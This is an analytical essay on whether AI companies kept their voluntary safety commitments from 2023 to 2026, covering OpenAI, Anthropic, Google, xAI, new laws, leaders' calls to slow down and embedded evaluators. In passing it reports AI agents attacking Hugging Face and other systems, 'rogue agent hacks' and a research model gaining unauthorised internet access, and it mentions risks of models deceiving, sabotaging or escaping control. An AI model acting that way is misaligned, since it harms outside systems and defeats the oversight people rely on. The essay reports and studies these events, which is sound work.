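Anyone can judge the leaders' reliability by comparing their companies' dated promises with what the companies did next. Since 2023 AI companies have made dozens of safety promises and kept many of the easy ones. How they acted when a promise became hard to keep is better evidence of whether people can rely on them.

### Eight commitments to the White House

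In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and publishing reports on what new models could and could not do. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI did not.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions and only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained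 parameters that a thief would need to run the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a lab might guard its weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The scores could also be too generous. One question was whether a company advances AI safety research, and the answer could be yes whether it devoted 2% of its computing power to that research or 20%. Wang and colleagues blame the wording of the commitments for much of this uncertainty, and recommend that future ones specify what counts as proof.

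Governments still favour voluntary pledges. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

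### The Seoul pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five labs, made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for dangers and respond to them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would also set the level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that level.

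GovAI counts 12 companies that have adopted safety frameworks, so the pledge probably had some effect. But in July 2026, nearly a year and a half after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged two companies that signed in Seoul, China's Z.ai and France's Mistral, to publish a full framework. The index grades companies' safety practices twice a year.

For the index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six subjects. They graded the companies on each subject, and the institute averaged the grades.

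| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Preparation for existential risks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |

These grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and is still listed as a C+ in one sentence of the index. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence.

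The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. In both the index and the White House study, a company that publishes more will tend to score better, so the two studies confirm each other less strongly than independent measurements would.

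The index's most important finding on promises, which is independent of its grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

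### OpenAI's computing power and its profit cap

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI broke up the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

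Those sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter. But Leike complained under his own name, and OpenAI disbanded the team before it could receive the full four years of computing power. OpenAI could still have used the promised amount for similar work elsewhere in the company, but it has not shown that it did.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had one unit a year then and tripled its supply every year, it would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. The team's 20% share would be 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while spending only 2% of its computing power on the problem.

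In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised that anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the possibility that AGI would make one company extremely rich. OpenAI abolished it in the restructuring of October 2025. Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not when there were many competitors.

The nonprofit got a 26% stake instead. To see what it gave up, suppose all the capped claims on OpenAI totalled $1 trillion.

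| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these invented numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. The cap was meant for that kind of extreme success.

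OpenAI also came close to giving up nonprofit control. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the business would run itself and the nonprofit would hold shares. It withdrew the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The final agreement preserved the nonprofit's power over the business's board and let a safety committee stop the release of a model. OpenAI has therefore formally kept its promise of nonprofit control, but public officials had a large part in that. Almost all the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so it is unclear how often the nonprofit would overrule the business.

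### Late reports at Google and xAI

Google promised in the White House commitments to publish a safety report for every significant new release. On 25 March 2025, it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and promoted it as its most intelligent model. It published a six-page document 22 days later, and critics complained that it had too little information to judge the model's risks. A fuller technical report followed in June. In an open letter in August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge.

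Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and it had called the March version experimental. But the public could use that version, and the label would not have reduced any danger it posed. Google broke its promise by publishing the report late, though there is no evidence that the delay harmed anyone. The promise was also easy to keep, since a lab that has tested its model properly has already done most of the work for the report.

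xAI did worse. On 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, it published an eight-page draft framework that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May with nothing published, and xAI released Grok 4 in July before finally publishing a framework on 20 August. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other leader, yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his lab.

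DeepMind's founders reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's leader, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the world changed, but anyone who joined DeepMind because of the ban had relied on a commitment he later helped to end.

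### When Anthropic has to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before going further.

Anthropic kept the most important of these promises to fall due. In May 2025 it introduced the required set of safeguards, called ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous biological advice and better protection against the theft of model weights. But eight days earlier it had changed the security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that so few employees could do this that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but the timing gives people reason to wonder whether Anthropic changed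 the standard to make it easier to meet. Anthropic has also admitted smaller lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The table compares *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current one.

| | Old policy | New policy |
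|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | A model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic has | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and either has a clear lead or faces only rivals with strong safety measures |
| What Anthropic must do | Use temporary safeguards that are just as good, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | With a lead, delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. Otherwise, delay until it is as careful as its rivals |
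| If a close rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

In the old text, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Under the new one, it must delay when it is ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

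The new duties do not cover the situation that people worry about most, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Neither condition for a delay is then met, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its rivals are safe.

The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. AI would have to be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress in a way that seemed likely to lead to still faster progress. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to that bar. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the company has reached it.

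The timing of the rewrite also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model could do that work, the old policy required the company to explain how it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, even though it had concluded that the old rule did not yet require one.

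Anthropic (2026) defends the change partly on scientific grounds. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. It also argues that the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has judged that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers without government help.

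GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. But they point out that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a risk report will never be one.

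Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what people thought it had promised. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let it loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote added in October 2024 also allowed this if any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Long before the rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it was misleading. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

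It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise before it came due. It followed its own procedure and explained the change publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring the rule. But it withdrew the promise when it thought it might have to keep it, and people may have joined the company or defended it because they believed it would stop.

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals in place of some of its old duties. One goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons filters and finds at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for doing the same. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It set the goal and judged the result itself, and it calls such goals targets, not commitments.

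### Restraint that cost something

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Two events in 2026 support his claim.

In April Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic was therefore holding back a product that its rivals could not yet match.

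The sacrifice was limited, because the restricted release brought Anthropic enormous publicity, and two months later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. But a company interested only in revenue would have sold Mythos to everyone in April. Anthropic's new policy doesn't include cyberattacks among its formal danger thresholds, so no written rule obliged the company to hold Mythos back. The decision is therefore better evidence about its motives than about whether it keeps promises.

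The dispute with the Pentagon was a clearer test of a stated commitment. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop all such restrictions. Anthropic refused and lost its contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors.

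In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

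The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue grew several-fold in the same year. But Amodei could not have known that when he refused, and such an act is evidence of sincerity because of what the person expects to lose. He kept to his limits under threats from his own government, while OpenAI negotiated to take Anthropic's place.

The limits were narrow, however. The Future of Life Institute describes a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, and in which Claude may have played a part. Asked about it, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. A company can keep a promise about autonomous weapons and still help a military choose targets. It will also have trouble telling whether a customer respected the limits if it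 doesn't know what the customer did.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept some safety promises too, though there is less public evidence of sacrifices on this scale. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and switched on the safeguards its framework required, although it had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice do serious harm. That month it also delayed a publicly downloadable model for more safety tests, then released it in August. It also paused some of its training in 2026.

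The caution that hurt Google most came before any of these frameworks existed. In 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about safety and its own reputation. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the lead. Google's executives could reasonably have concluded that cautious companies lose ground to their competitors, and Google has released models much faster since.

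Delaying a release does not always hurt a company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors reward caution, companies give up less by being cautious, so their caution is weaker evidence of sincerity but easier to repeat.

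### If a rival does it first

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has written an exception for careless competitors into its rules. In April 2025 it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still be more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its precautions may work for society only if other developers take similar ones. The Seoul pledge contained no such exception, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

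An exception like this is reasonable for one company. If a rival has already released a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second lab protects hardly anyone by withholding the same information. But if every company has such an exception, each company's promise becomes less reliable. Suppose each of five labs has a 90% chance of keeping a certain safeguard on its own, but will drop it if any of the others does. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so each lab's promise is 59% reliable rather than 90%.

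A conditional promise can also discourage cheating. A lab that drops a safeguard to get ahead gains little if its rivals immediately do the same, much as a shop has less reason to cut prices when its competitors promise to match them. This works only if labs can see what their rivals are doing, and they often can't. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its conditions are met. A lab under commercial pressure may then assume the worst about its rivals, because it can then continue without breaking its promise.

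So far, the companies have weakened their safety rules mainly in anticipation of future problems. Anthropic writes in its current policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers continue, "has not yet arisen". One expert who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost".

### What the law now requires

Some of these promises have become legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to the National Law Review, they must review the framework every year, update it within 30 days of any material change, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic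 risks from using their models internally, and they face penalties for materially false statements about their compliance, according to another National Law Review article. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own rules but lets it change them. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Even if its old pledge to pause had been part of the framework the law requires, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text.

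New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which they can agree to do by following an official code of practice. Under the code, a developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, although the developer sets its own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act applies to all of them.

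| Law | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's $1 million fine would matter mostly for the embarrassment, because Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A fine of 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the state's law, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

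No fine under any of these safety rules had become public by early December 2026. The closest thing to a test came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable of cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own, which the company had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act independently for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can word them loosely and then be the first to interpret them.

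The public can't yet tell how well the reporting system works either. California will start publishing summaries of safety incidents in 2027, but it will combine the reports and remove the companies' names.

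## The leaders' calls in 2026 to slow down

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Business people rarely ask for slower progress on the product they sell, so the calls are some evidence against critics' view that these men want only money and power. But agreeing with an essay takes little effort, so the strength of that evidence depends on what each leader gave up.

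### Two alarms and three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process could become too fast for people to control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could soon run a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

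Under his remedy, which he calls pacing, companies could keep training models but would take long enough to align and safeguard each one. Outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who get lasting, employee-like access to a lab. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for its rivals. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

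Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states, though Amodei admits that it would be hard to verify whether those states complied.

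He also said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research but a less convincing one about other work, because legislators and security engineers could have used the extra time whatever the models could do.

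Anthropic had already moved towards this position in June, when it argued that people should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development if necessary, according to The Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". So Amodei's September essay was not simply a response to Coxon's resignation, which had alarmed the public a few days earlier.

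### Who agreed and who refused

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, recorded the first replies, and Huamani collected the rest four days later.

| Leader | Response | What he offered or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Labs could test one another's models, as he had suggested in the summer |
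| Hassabis | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | A standards body to test frontier models |
| Nadella | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | He liked the idea of embedded evaluators but wanted many more countries and fields to have a say |
| Suleyman | Shared the aim of safe development | He objected to treating models, particularly Claude, like people |
| Zuckerberg | Refused a coordinated slowdown | Each lab should set its own safe pace |
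| Huang | Refused | No new laws or regulations |

Altman's agreement committed him to less than it seemed to. He said that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety work have significant costs. By that definition, a company is pacing itself whenever it puts any resources into safety that it could have used to move faster. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had gone further a few days earlier, writing that the company would support international rules on when development should "slow or stop" and would work with other labs whether or not the government helped.

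Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American stockbrokers fund that authority, and it can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could have more power over a lab than evaluators who work there at the lab's invitation, although the body's members would be funding it. Nadella insisted that "a handful of entities" must not control the process. That worry is reasonable, and wider control would also suit Microsoft, which depends on models from companies it doesn't control.

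Huang called AI leaders "irresponsible" for frightening the public with doomsday stories and said they must have "ulterior reasons", according to Fortune. He and Zuckerberg could easily have won some praise by agreeing with Amodei and then changing nothing, so their refusal to agree is slight evidence of their honesty, even if one disagrees with their judgement.

### From the White House to the November essay

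On 29 September Trump met several of the leaders, and their companies signed his accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang among those present, with Brockman representing OpenAI. Altman was launching new products at OpenAI's developer conference that day. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during his speech that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents first attacked outsiders.

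The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators, as Amodei had done, and for protection against models accessing systems they should not. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. None of the terms in these reports requires anyone to slow down. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

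Two months later, in his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of frontier models, let outsiders test them and admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted the law to pace the frontier and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, the government could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions.

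The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. He points out that labs have for years used AI for routine research work, such as writing code that filters data. The wait is meant to separate that work from a model building its successor, which would build the next, without anyone understanding what was happening.

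He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions are also evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a weak federal law to replace strong state ones.

Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic would take on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try out a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage about the delay, which is at least six weeks long, from November to January. Anthropic wanted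 the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

### Sincerity, advantage or cheap talk

Amodei may simply have changed his mind. He named two events that would worry anyone who already feared AI, and his own company's models had also broken into other people's systems. Even one of his sharpest critics, the internet politics scholar Dave Karpf, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though he says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that he does not believe the same of Altman or Musk.

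But Karpf also thinks sincerity is not enough. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company. Anthropic already does much of the testing Amodei wants to make compulsory. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion has some basis, since an agreement to limit progress could protect the leading firms from competition as well as the public from AI.

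Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and on the day he published it, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models.

Whether the speed limit in the November essay would protect Anthropic's lead depends on how legislators wrote it. If "significantly greater capabilities" meant greater than those of every rival's model, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could use those two or three months to catch up. If it meant greater than those of the company's own previous model, every lab would have to wait and Anthropic would stay ahead.

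The leaders may also have asked for something they did not expect to get. Fortune reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor China's president, Xi Jinping, had heeded their appeals. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei wants China's cooperation but also wants to keep it short of chips, so Beijing may see his plan as such a deal. A leader who says he will slow down once Washington and Beijing agree can expect not to have to do so for some time.

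According to CA23 (2026) in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic is hurrying to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, after which it will stop and use its lead for alignment research. That would explain how Amodei can sincerely warn about speed and keep building. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave little time for the research.

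### Why not stop the riskiest research?

Olson thinks the plan is much too weak for the danger Amodei describes. Amodei agreed with Coxon's views in television interviews, and Olson argues that if he meant it, he would halt his company's work on AI that can create its own successors. She thinks embedded auditors would only delay the problem. She points to the biologists who in 1974 called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments that they feared could be hazardous.

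The biologists' halt worked, and researchers resumed under safety rules after a conference in 1975. But most of those biologists worked at universities on public grants, so they could wait more easily than AI companies, which have investors, customers and large computing bills.

Olson answers that Anthropic could afford to stop this research too. Many businesses want smaller, cheaper models, and most have not worked out how to use the models they already have. OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July as customers looked harder at their spending. Anthropic could make good money helping these businesses, in what she calls the "more boring role of IT provider".

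She may be right about how much money existing models could make, but a lab that only installed them would soon face rivals selling better ones. Its investors also paid for something more ambitious. Still, she has found an option between carrying on and shutting down, which is for Anthropic to keep training models and stop only the work on automating its own research. Amodei says that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised", but the wait he proposes would slow progress towards it without forbidding it.

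### The evaluator at the next desk

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using the company's equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so it has more reason than METR to please the company.

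Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. He says a more accurate comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks evaluators with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for one.

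Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. METR takes no cash from AI companies, so it does not depend on them in that way. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finds several other reasons to doubt its independence:

- METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff.
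- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- It accepts free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot of money.
- It received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.
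- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The funding chain is the weakest of these points. Gyges admits that METR has mostly cut its earlier tie to Coefficient, and cannot prove that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. The social ties matter more, because people find it hard to accuse their friends. A government agency would face part of this problem too, since few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. It would have powers that Anthropic could not take away, but these would not guarantee success. American supervisors had legal authority over Silicon Valley Bank and had found some of its weaknesses, but they did not act forcefully enough to prevent its collapse in 2023.

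METR's conduct so far gives some reason to trust it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left out.

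EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of its research speed, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason for a company that wants the race to slow down, though it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide.

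Cotra (2026), who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why redactions matter so much. She argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If outsiders receive only a conclusion, they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. She therefore thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators.

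### What makes a sacrifice convincing

The economist Michael Spence developed the idea of costly signals in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A simple version of the idea shows how much a company has to sacrifice before the sacrifice is evidence that its leader is sincere.

Suppose a delay costs a company c and the company gains b from looking careful, perhaps because it attracts better recruits. A leader who cares only about money will delay if c is less than b. A leader who also cares about safety, and values the extra safety at v, will delay if c is less than b + v. The delay separates the two leaders only when its cost lies between those limits:

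b < c < b + v

Suppose looking careful is worth $3 billion to each of two leaders, and only the sincere one also values the extra safety, at $4 billion. Both would accept a delay that cost $1 billion, so accepting it would not show which leader is sincere. Only the sincere one would accept a cost of $5 billion. Neither would accept $8 billion, so a leader who refuses a cost that large may still be sincere.

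Conditional promises are usually cheap. If slowing down would cost a company $10 billion, and there is a 2% chance that its rivals and the government will meet its conditions, the promise has an expected cost of $200 million.

| Act in 2026 | What the company gave up | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August | Some development time | Concern about the model's cyberattack abilities, weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
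| Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in the summer | Several weeks of training | It had just reported incidents of its own |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | About 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI put off its share offering | Money from public investors, for now | It had just lowered its revenue figure |
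| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks at one stage | Perhaps its normal schedule |
| Anthropic went ahead with its share offering in November | Nothing | – |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's summer pause, and OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. All three pauses between the summer and October were responses to known dangers. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash is doing the right thing, but an airline run by someone who cared only about profit would normally do the same. The pauses are therefore only weak evidence about the leaders' motives.

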